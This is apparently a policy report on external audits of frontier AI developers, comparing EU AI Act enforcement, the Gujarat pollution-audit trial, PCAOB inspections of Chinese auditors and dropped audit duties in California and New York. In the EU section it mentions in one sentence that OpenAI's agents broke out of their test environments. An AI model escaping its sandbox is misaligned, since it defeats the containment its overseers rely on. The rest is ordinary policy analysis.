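For general-purpose AI models, the EU's AI Act relies on an authority that can examine developers when it wants to, rather than requiring them to hire an outside auditor every year. All developers of such models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that these extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

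The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that the Commission can restrict access to the market.

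Suppose the AI Office suspects that Tarn has skipped its biological weapons tests. It can request the test logs and set a deadline. If Tarn's answer is insufficient, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Tarn would not control when the request came or who evaluated the model.

But if the AI Office never asks, Tarn may go for years without an outside check, whereas a yearly audit examines even companies that nobody suspects. For a smaller developer, the fine may be too small to make up for the lack of a yearly audit. If Tarn's revenue were $500 million, the maximum fine would be about €15 million, and a 9% chance of paying it would cost €1.35 million on average. That is less than the $3 million Tarn saved by skipping its audit in the earlier example, though the threat of losing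 the European market could still deter it. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, and the same 9% chance would cost $135 million on average.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of advanced models who sign the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework. At least once a year, they must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They must do so sooner if they have good reason to think that the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it has seriously weakened. This assessment covers more than the Illinois audit, but developers carry it out themselves.

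The code doesn't require outside assurance of the developer's risk management. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), it asks a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing its processes and to report the results to the board. The developer can use its own staff or hire an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues think internal auditors usefully complement outside evaluators because the company can more easily trust them with sensitive information. They acknowledge that these auditors may struggle to be independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder.

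The code asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test an advanced model unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search. The second exception is reasonable while few organizations can do the work, but a developer might search half-heartedly and then rely on it.

These evaluations cover the model, not the whole company, so no independent party would have to check whether Tarn's staff followed its two-signature rule. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside checks covered compliance with companies' own safety frameworks. The Illinois audit would check that compliance, so the two systems could complement each other for a developer that operates in both places.

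### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, gives August 24. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. A second set asked about model safety, security, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but a senior official reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

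The office can use a legal power to ask how companies carry out external evaluations, which the code asks for only on a voluntary basis. Mondaq describes requests to developers of general-purpose models as legally binding, with a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that an answer was optional.

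In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, journalists asked the Commission whether the AI Act gave it any means to respond. A spokesman answered that the law was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). These could make its power to evaluate models much more credible, because it would rely less on developers' equipment and results.

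So far, the Commission is known to have used these powers only to make requests and issue warnings, which is unsurprising after four months. It took two years to fine X under a law it had already been enforcing, and testing a frontier model is probably harder than examining an advertising archive. American officials have also accused the EU of singling out American companies, which may make the Commission more cautious about restricting a leading American model. Until the Commission imposes a first fine or restriction, developers will have to guess how likely it is to act.

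## Gujarat: an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors

The laws in Illinois, New York and the EU all leave the audited company to choose and pay its auditor, so their records can't show what would happen if somebody else did. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested such a change. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it in 2009 and 2010 with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned factories to either the existing audit system or a reformed one, so the reform is the most likely cause of any large difference that later appeared between the two groups.

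### The audit market before the reform

The High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits in 1996, when the board's own inspections seemed to be failing. The board oversees about 20,000 plants, and those with high pollution potential must be audited. In the part of the system the researchers studied, a plant hires a certified private firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollution in the plant's air and wastewater. The firm must send its report to the plant and the board by February 15 of the following year.

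On paper, these rules are stricter than the Illinois act. The report has a due date, and the board can close a plant that files nothing and disconnect its water and electricity. An audit firm may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off a firm that files false reports.

Audit prices suggested the system wasn't working. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors often can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them, but it lost the case.

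### Four changes

The trial covered all 473 plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that appeared to require this kind of audit. Most were textile factories. The researchers put 233 plants under the reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the reformed system, a plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. It couldn't choose a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one. The auditor's fee came from a central pool raised for the study. In the first year, the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of what the auditor reported, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.

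The third change was a repeat check, which the researchers called a backcheck. Staff from engineering colleges visited the plants unannounced and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these visits happened within ten days of the audit visit. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated:

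*error* = (*auditor's reading* − *repeat reading*) ÷ *standard deviation of the repeat readings*

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts different pollutants on one scale. If an auditor reported 140 units, the college found 220 and the standard deviation was 160, the error was −0.5. The researchers averaged the errors for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees, but auditors in the top half earned 50% more than those in the bottom quarter.

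### How the reports changed

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated auditors' readings at plants in both groups. Auditors hadn't been told that their readings at plants under the old system could be checked, so the repeat readings there showed how they reported when they expected no one to check.

The readings for airborne particles from boiler chimneys are the clearest example. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If plants had been aiming to meet the limit as cheaply as possible, the colleges' readings would have clustered just below it too, so the auditors were evidently inventing figures that looked acceptable.

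| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Pollutant readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |
| Plants that filed a report for 2010 | 64% | 70% |

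The first row is the gap between the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit and the share that the colleges found to be within it. The reform cut this gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could rule out that the reform simply attracted more honest firms. When they compared reports by the same firm across the two groups, readings at the reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The firms had the same certification and presumably much the same skills in both groups. Rules about who may be an auditor, such as the qualifications Illinois requires, would therefore not have fixed the problem by themselves.

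The reform made reports more accurate (substantive compliance) but had little effect on whether plants filed them (formal compliance). In each year the difference in filing between the groups was small enough to be chance, and about 30% of the plants under the reform filed nothing, despite the threat of closure. Some had shut down or changed their products, others disputed that they owed an audit, as many New York employers did, and some took the risk of being closed.

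### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had not filed reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and they found no clear effect on air pollution.

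The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Pollution fell without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them were still above the limit afterwards. This fits how the board punished plants. When a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's actions were closure warnings or disconnections, and the rest were letters and citations. Above ten times the limit, more than 70% were closure warnings or disconnections. An honest report therefore exposed a very dirty plant to much harsher punishment than a plant slightly over the limit.

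The evidence that plants became cleaner is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction in pollution fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were real because those plants had long records of violations. The effect was also smaller, and no longer statistically clear, among plants that had filed reports. The researchers suspect that the dirtiest plants under the old system avoided filing, which would make those that did file look cleaner than the group as a whole.

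Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from less pollution. They caution that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out part of what plants spent to reduce pollution.

### Which changes did the work

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. Testing the parts separately would have required many more plants. The researchers also doubted that some parts would work alone. If an auditor receives a higher fee and nobody checks its work, it can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If a regulator checks readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking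 measurements.

Two findings bear on the separate effects, but both are weaker evidence than the main result because neither comes from random assignment. First, reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, with no similar jump at the other plants. Accuracy pay is a good explanation, though something else could have changed for the reformed group at the same time. Second, audit firms whose readings the colleges had recently repeated became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized checks could happen there too.

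The trial made several changes at once, including pooling auditors' pay, so the whole effect can't be credited to any one of them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, cites the trial as showing that audits became more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool of government funds. But the researchers had raised the money for the study themselves. The paper's advice that the audited party should ideally neither select nor pay its auditor is consistent with the trial. The trial did not test what would happen if a legislature pooled the fees but let companies keep choosing their auditors.

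### Why extra inspections did little

The board could also have tried to get better information by sending its own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second trial, in which the same researchers tested this. The second trial overlapped with the first and covered 960 plants, including all 473 from the audit trial. The researchers excluded plants with extra inspections from their analysis of pollution in the audit trial, so the inspections can't explain the fall in pollution there.

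In the year before the second trial, plants received about 1.2 inspections each on average, and around 40% got fewer than the rules prescribed. The researchers then chose half of the plants at random for extra visits, so officials couldn't choose where those visits went. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, each of these plants was due for a visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

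The program at least doubled the number of inspections, but plants became only slightly more compliant. In one comparison from the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), 59.5% of readings were within the limit at plants with ordinary inspections, and the share was about 2.5 percentage points higher at plants in the program. Average pollution was almost the same in the two groups. The researchers also sent some plants letters reminding them of the limits, but the letters had no significant effect.

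The board could order plants to close. The supplement describes one plant that the board inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close four months later. The plant installed pollution equipment within about two weeks. Inspectors returned several times and evidently found the equipment inadequate, because the board ordered a second closure in May 2009. It let the plant reopen in June, after the plant changed its production process. Officials didn't know which inspection reports came from the extra visits, and they treated similar findings alike in both groups, so leniency toward the extra findings doesn't explain the weak result.

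Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on suspected heavy polluters. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The random extra visits found fewer extreme violators, the only plants likely to face expensive penalties. A plant slightly over the limit could receive two more visits a year and lose little. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on their model of how plants and officials behave, but the comparison of what the inspectors found supports the same conclusion.

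Random checks seemed to work on the auditors, so randomness wasn't the problem. In the audit trial's second year, even a moderate error could cost an auditor part of its fee, while a moderate violation by a plant usually led to a letter. Random visits can also work on companies in other settings. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied American workplace-safety inspections, some of which the regulator had allocated at random. Each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years, although better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many.

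Officials in Gujarat targeted their visits even though they had poor information about which plants were polluting. The 2018 study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions, and more accurate audits are one way to improve monitoring. In Illinois, every large developer must be audited, so what auditors examine inside each company will matter more than which company they examine. An auditor who concentrates on the two most dangerous models may learn more than one who spreads its time evenly over ten.

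### How far the results apply to AI audits

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors, and they knew of no market where companies didn't. They caution, however, that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The finding about auditors' incentives should still apply fairly well to AI, but the repeat checks are harder to copy.

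A college in Gujarat could repeat a reading without the plant's records. Suppose Pell reports that Tarn always followed its two-signature rule for copying model weights. A second reviewer could sample fifty copying events from the logs and check for missing signatures, which is reasonably close to repeating a measurement. But both reviewers would depend on logs that Tarn keeps. If Tarn had deleted the worst entries, the second reviewer would reach the same wrong conclusion as Pell.

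Suppose Pell judges that Tarn's tests for biological weapons were thorough enough, and the second reviewer disagrees. There may be no measurement to settle who is right. Paying Pell for agreement would then reward it for guessing the other reviewer's opinion, and two cautious firms could learn to agree on bland conclusions. Auditors of platforms in the EU already readily avoid judgments that someone might later contradict.

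More precise promises from developers would make audits easier to repeat. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) observes that AI audits are easier and give clearer results when their goals are as precise as possible. If a rule names the tests, the minimum number of attempts and the pass mark, a second reviewer can repeat the tests, provided the developer has kept a copy of the model it tested. But a developer that writes its own rules and expects repeat checks has a reason to write fewer precise rules.

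The number of audit firms matters too. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked for the plants in the trial in the first year and 34 in the second, so a plant couldn't predict which one it would get. If only two firms can audit a frontier developer, Tarn has an even chance of getting the one it prefers. Both firms would also expect to deal with the same few developers repeatedly, so if developers could influence who stays on the list, neither firm would want a reputation for being difficult.

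A small market also makes it hard to keep an auditor financially independent. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often use 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a benchmark for dependence on a client. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven for 10%. There may not be that many large developers willing or obliged to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor could stay under such a limit more easily by also working for other kinds of companies. Pooled fees would address the problem more directly, as long as the developers didn't control the pool.

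Gujarat's auditors could finish in three one-day visits, but an auditor might need months to understand an AI developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, which saves money but gives auditor and client more time to become friendly. Public appointment can also cause delays. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that it adds a layer of bureaucracy, and that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public authority would. In Illinois, a slow appointment would give a developer another excuse for a late report.

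Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, even when clients choose them, but that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. The trial lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked. Frontier AI has few experts, so a second reviewer may well be a former colleague of the first, or hope to work later for the developer being audited.

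More accurate audit reports may also change behavior less in Illinois than they did in Gujarat. The plants that cut their pollution were mainly those that could be closed or lose electricity if an auditor reported accurately. Illinois officials have no comparable power under the audit law. An assigned, well-paid auditor could still embarrass a developer publicly, but the Gujarat trial didn't test whether embarrassment is enough, because the regulator there could already shut plants down.

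## Audit inspections in China and the threat of delisting

In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked auditors' work only during a two-year trial. The United States has a permanent body for this, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. For more than a decade, China kept PCAOB inspectors out of audit firms on its territory. In December 2020 a new US law threatened to ban those firms' clients from American stock exchanges, and by September 2022 the inspectors were reading Chinese audit files. The dispute offers rare evidence of how automatic exclusion from a market works as a penalty.

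### A filing deadline and a check on the auditors

Companies listed in the United States must file audited accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator (Linklaters, *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*). Under SEC rules, the largest American companies must file within 60 days of the end of their financial year and the smallest within 90, while most foreign companies have four months. The auditor has to finish before the company can file a complete report, and the accounts must cover the whole year. If these rules applied to Tarn's safety audit, Tarn couldn't wait eleven months for Pell's report or leave out the months after a risky release.

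A company that will miss the deadline can get about two more weeks by notifying the SEC. After that, the stock exchange can start to delist the company, though it usually allows some months to catch up. The SEC can also revoke the registration of the company's shares. Investors know the due date, so they notice a missing report quickly.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as in Illinois, but the PCAOB inspects the auditor's work. According to Finance News Network's *SEC Appoints New Leadership to Audit Watchdog* (2026), Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals and failed audits at Enron and WorldCom, two large companies that went bankrupt. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects them and disciplines them, under SEC supervision. Inspectors pick some of a firm's past audits, read the work papers (the auditor's records of what it checked)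 and judge whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

The U.S. Code lets the PCAOB demand testimony and work papers from a registered firm "wherever domiciled", and suspend or revoke the registration of a firm that won't cooperate with an investigation. The board can also ask the SEC to subpoena other people, including the audited company. Illinois officials have no comparable power over Pell under the audit law.

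### How China kept the inspectors out

In practice the PCAOB needs the cooperation of foreign governments to inspect firms abroad. Gensler (2021), then chair of the SEC, wrote that more than 50 jurisdictions had cooperated but that China and Hong Kong historically had not. Chinese authorities treated some audits as sensitive, such as those of large state-owned companies, so an audit firm in Shanghai would have had to defy its own government to open its files to inspectors.

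The firms' clients stayed listed. A Chinese company could file its accounts on time every year with a signed audit opinion, even though the PCAOB could not check the audit work. The PCAOB could have tried to strike off Chinese firms that refused to cooperate with investigations. But striking off the main ones would probably have left many companies without an auditor allowed to sign their accounts, which would have hurt the American investors who held their shares. Officials find a penalty harder to choose the more it harms bystanders such as these companies and investors.

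### The count toward a trading ban

The U.S. *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020) took away most of that choice. Both chambers of Congress passed it unanimously, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The PCAOB first determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting or investigating audit firms "completely". The SEC then identifies the listed companies that use those firms. Each year in which the SEC identifies a company is a "non-inspection year" for that company. Under the original text, after three such years in a row the SEC "shall prohibit" trading in the company's shares, on exchanges and over the counter.

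Suppose Sorrel, a fictional Chinese manufacturer listed in New York, uses an auditor in Shanghai that the PCAOB can't inspect. If 2021, 2022 and 2023 all counted as non-inspection years, the SEC would have to ban trading in Sorrel's shares in 2024. Sorrel could get the ban lifted by hiring a firm that the PCAOB had inspected. If it later had even one more non-inspection year, the ban would return and last at least five years. For each non-inspection year, Sorrel would also have to disclose what share of the company the Chinese government owned and name any Communist Party officials on its board.

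On December 29, 2022, Congress cut the count from three years to two. It also extended the act to cover obstruction by any foreign authority. The original act covered obstruction only by authorities in the place where the audit firm had its office, so it might not have applied if Beijing had blocked the inspection of an office in Singapore.

A year counts toward the ban if inspectors can't inspect the auditor, even if they had no visit planned. According to Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024), the auditors of other US-listed companies must be inspected every three years. Sorrel could therefore face a ban after two years of obstruction even if its auditor wasn't due for an inspection until the third.

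Before any company can be delisted, PCAOB officials must decide whether their access is complete. They might be tempted to accept partial access, because they know that declaring it incomplete could eventually remove a large group of companies from the market. Once they have declared access incomplete for enough years, however, the SEC has no discretion under the law to spare a company.

### The 2022 agreement

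On December 16, 2021, the PCAOB determined that it couldn't completely inspect or investigate firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. In March 2022 it opened three investigations there and began requesting documents. China's securities regulator began helping with those requests in April, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), and on August 26 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the regulator and China's finance ministry.

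The PCAOB had set three conditions for complete access. It alone would choose which firms and audits to examine. Inspectors would see complete, unredacted work papers and could keep copies of what they needed. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits. These terms give inspectors stronger rights than Pell would have inside Tarn under the Illinois act.

The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC's firm in Hong Kong. The inspectors chose audits of the kinds that China had previously withheld, including those of state-owned companies. They twice required the Chinese authorities to transfer a large batch of documents by a fixed date, and both batches arrived on time. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit to their list.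 Late additions make it harder for a firm to prepare only the files it expects inspectors to open.

On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 determinations, which reset the count for every company, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). The PCAOB itself is the source for how well the test went, and it had good reason to announce a success. The reports it published the following May offer some reassurance, because inspectors who had seen only harmless files would probably not have found so much wrong.

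### What the first inspections found

PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed: all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A deficiency is serious when the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. CFO Dive reported that the deficiencies involved revenue, internal controls, journal entries and auditor independence, among other areas.

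In the same year, inspectors expected to find deficiencies this serious in about 40% of the audits they reviewed worldwide, according to *Chair Williams Statement on Rise in Audit Deficiency Rates*, by Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB. The Chinese rate was about twice as high, but it came from only eight audits, and inspectors had looked for risky ones. The PCAOB also said that it usually finds high rates when it first inspects a country. So the results don't show that Chinese auditors were worse than other auditors inspected for the first time, or that the companies' accounts were wrong, since an auditor can fail to check figures that are accurate.

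The findings do show that companies can meet a strict filing deadline with poor audits. The companies had filed signed opinions, but in most of the cases reviewed the auditor hadn't done enough work to justify its signature. The worldwide figures also suggest that inspections have a limited effect on audit quality. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies rose from about 29% in 2020 to 40% in 2022, almost two decades after the PCAOB was founded. Inspectors often choose difficult audits, so the share among all audits may be lower.

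Inspected firms have a reason to fix weaknesses in their quality controls, because the PCAOB publishes those weaknesses only if the firm fails to fix them within a year. The Illinois act has no equivalent for Pell or Tarn. The PCAOB can also punish individuals. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) links to its March 2024 report that the PCAOB had penalized three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm.

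### Whether inspection access improves audits

Before 2022, some governments refused to admit PCAOB inspectors, which gave researchers a useful comparison. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. All the auditors were supposed to face inspections, but some worked in countries that prohibited them.

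Nobody could repeat these audits, so Lamoreaux used three indirect measures of quality: how often auditors issued a going-concern warning (a statement that they doubted the client could stay in business for another year), how often they reported weaknesses in a client's internal controls, and how far managers appeared to have adjusted their reported earnings. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings and reported more weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of adjusted earnings. Lamoreaux found better audits whether or not a country had its own audit regulator, so PCAOB access seems to add something to local oversight.

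The study found an association, which is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because governments weren't assigned at random to admit or refuse inspectors. A country that refuses may also have weaker courts or more state-owned companies, and either could affect its audits. The measures are also ambiguous. An auditor might issue more warnings because it examined its clients more carefully, because the clients were in worse shape, or because it wanted to avoid criticism from an inspector.

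Access can also improve audits without an inspection, because an auditor may work more carefully knowing that inspectors could come. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, separated this effect from that of an actual inspection by looking at what happened after an audit firm's first inspection. They studied companies from 55 countries that weren't listed in the United States but used foreign audit firms registered with the PCAOB. The first inspection improved these companies' audits beyond any effect from the threat of inspection.

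This result supports Lamoreaux's and extends it to clients outside the American market that the inspections were meant to protect. The audit firms had apparently improved their audits in general, not just those that inspectors might review. The repeat checks in Gujarat also seemed to improve audits at plants outside the reform.

Investors seem to trust inspected audits more. The PCAOB's inspections began at different times for different American companies, depending on their auditors and financial years. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used these differences to separate the effect of inspections from general changes in the market. It found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings once inspections had started, as they would if investors found the reported figures more credible. This is evidence about what investors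 believed, and they could have trusted the figures too much.

These studies suggest that inspecting even a few of Pell's audits could improve the rest. The effect might be smaller in AI, which lacks the detailed auditing standards that PCAOB inspectors rely on.

### Whether the threat of a ban opened the files

Williams said in a PCAOB statement that the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had a reason to praise a law that strengthened her agency, but the sequence of events supports her claim. China had refused complete access for more than a decade. It began to help with document requests four months after the PCAOB's first determination, and admitted inspectors well before any company could reach three non-inspection years.

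Diplomacy alone explains this timing less well, because talks had been under way for years. In December 2011, Caixin reported hopes that cooperation on audit oversight would restart early the next year. In December 2021, eleven days before the PCAOB's determination, it reported that China's securities regulator saw "positive progress". That may have been true, and the two sides did have to negotiate how inspectors would handle sensitive files. But the ban had been law for a year by then, so the progress could have been a response to the threat of delisting.

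A second explanation is that China wanted its companies to keep their access to American investors. About 200 companies could have lost their listings, according to Rappler (2023). The threat was powerful because China wanted this access, so this explanation doesn't compete with the ban as a cause. It would compete if the Chinese government had come to value foreign capital more in 2022 for some other reason, such as a weaker economy. That is possible, and we can't observe what China would have done under the same conditions without the law.

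The threat of a ban isn't always necessary, since more than 50 jurisdictions cooperated, most of them presumably without such a threat. Congress shortened the countdown to a ban only after the PCAOB had finished its test, so that change can't have produced the first access. Thomson Reuters described it as extra pressure on China to keep the files open. The SEC never had to impose the ban. The 2020 act most likely worked by setting a deadline for a negotiation that had lacked one and by giving China more to lose if the talks failed.

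A ban could put more direct pressure on an AI developer. Sorrel couldn't order its auditor to open the audit files. It could only change auditors or hope that its government would give way. Tarn holds its own logs, so it could end a ban by letting Pell finish the audit. But two or three years is a long time to wait when a developer may release several generations of models in that period. And if many businesses in Illinois relied on Tarn's model, officials might accept a poor audit rather than cut them off.

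### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB has since come under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its duties to the SEC, but the final law left this out. The SEC removed the PCAOB's previous head, Finance News Network reported, and in January 2026 appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the accounting firm EY. He knows how large audit firms work, but critics of the profession could reasonably worry that he will be sympathetic to those firms.

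The SEC also approves the PCAOB's budget. It cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chairman's pay by 52% (SEC, 2026). In November the PCAOB approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12% less than in 2025. Listed companies and brokers pay most of the cost through a compulsory fee, so no single company can punish the PCAOB by withholding money, but the SEC can shrink the PCAOB by lowering the fee for everyone.

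The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, compared the fee to a tax and argued that the PCAOB can be cheaper and still effective. A smaller budget doesn't prove that inspections have become worse, particularly after large cuts in board members' pay. But enforcement actions also fell in 2025, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The PCAOB has delayed its new standard for audit firms' quality controls, and Logothetis has asked which of its requirements are unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). Under the new five-year strategy, enforcement will focus on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An auditor who skips checks on accounts that turn out to be accurate may therefore have less to fear. If a proposed overseer of AI auditors took the same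 approach, Pell might face action for a careless audit only after an accident.

Logothetis has said he wants a more modern regulator and warned in June 2026 that the PCAOB otherwise risked "becoming obsolete", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026). In October he spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator. Caixin reported that the American side again said it would not lower its standards there. China Economic Review reported in *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) that the visit came as Washington was examining the 2022 agreement more closely.

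The threat of delisting depends on the PCAOB's staffing and its leaders' willingness to act, because the count toward delisting starts only when the PCAOB determines that a government has blocked its access. If the PCAOB had too few inspectors to test that access thoroughly, or leaders reluctant to start a dispute with China, Sorrel could stay listed without anybody having examined its auditor's work.

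## California and New York State: audit duties dropped, auditors registered

Legislators in California and New York considered a yearly audit requirement before Illinois adopted one, but both states dropped it before an AI safety bill became law. In September 2026 California chose instead to regulate who may audit an AI company, but it doesn't require any company to hire an auditor.

### How the audit clauses disappeared

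California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to "annually retain a third-party auditor" from 2026. Illinois later used almost the same words, which leave it unclear whether a company must complete an audit every year or only hire an auditor. This ambiguity dates back at least to SB 1047.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and objected to "stringent standards" for even the most basic functions of AI systems, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation. He was objecting to the whole bill, so his view of audits is largely unclear from these remarks. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they concluded that the industry needed independent third-party evaluations, according to CalMatters'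 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Wiener added an audit duty to his next bill, SB 53, the following month. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) describes it as a yearly audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The duty would have begun only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The version of SB 53 that Newsom signed in September 2025 had no audit duty. Other late amendments also favored developers, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowing some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

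Early versions of New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, contained a similar audit duty. The sponsors dropped it before the Legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in both states.

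A shortage of auditors is a good reason to delay an audit duty but a weaker reason to delete it, and the July version of SB 53 already included a delay. Pressure from developers probably explains more of the change in California, given the direction of the other amendments. Illinois faced the same shortage in 2026 and chose a start date two years earlier than the one California had abandoned.

### What the enacted laws require instead

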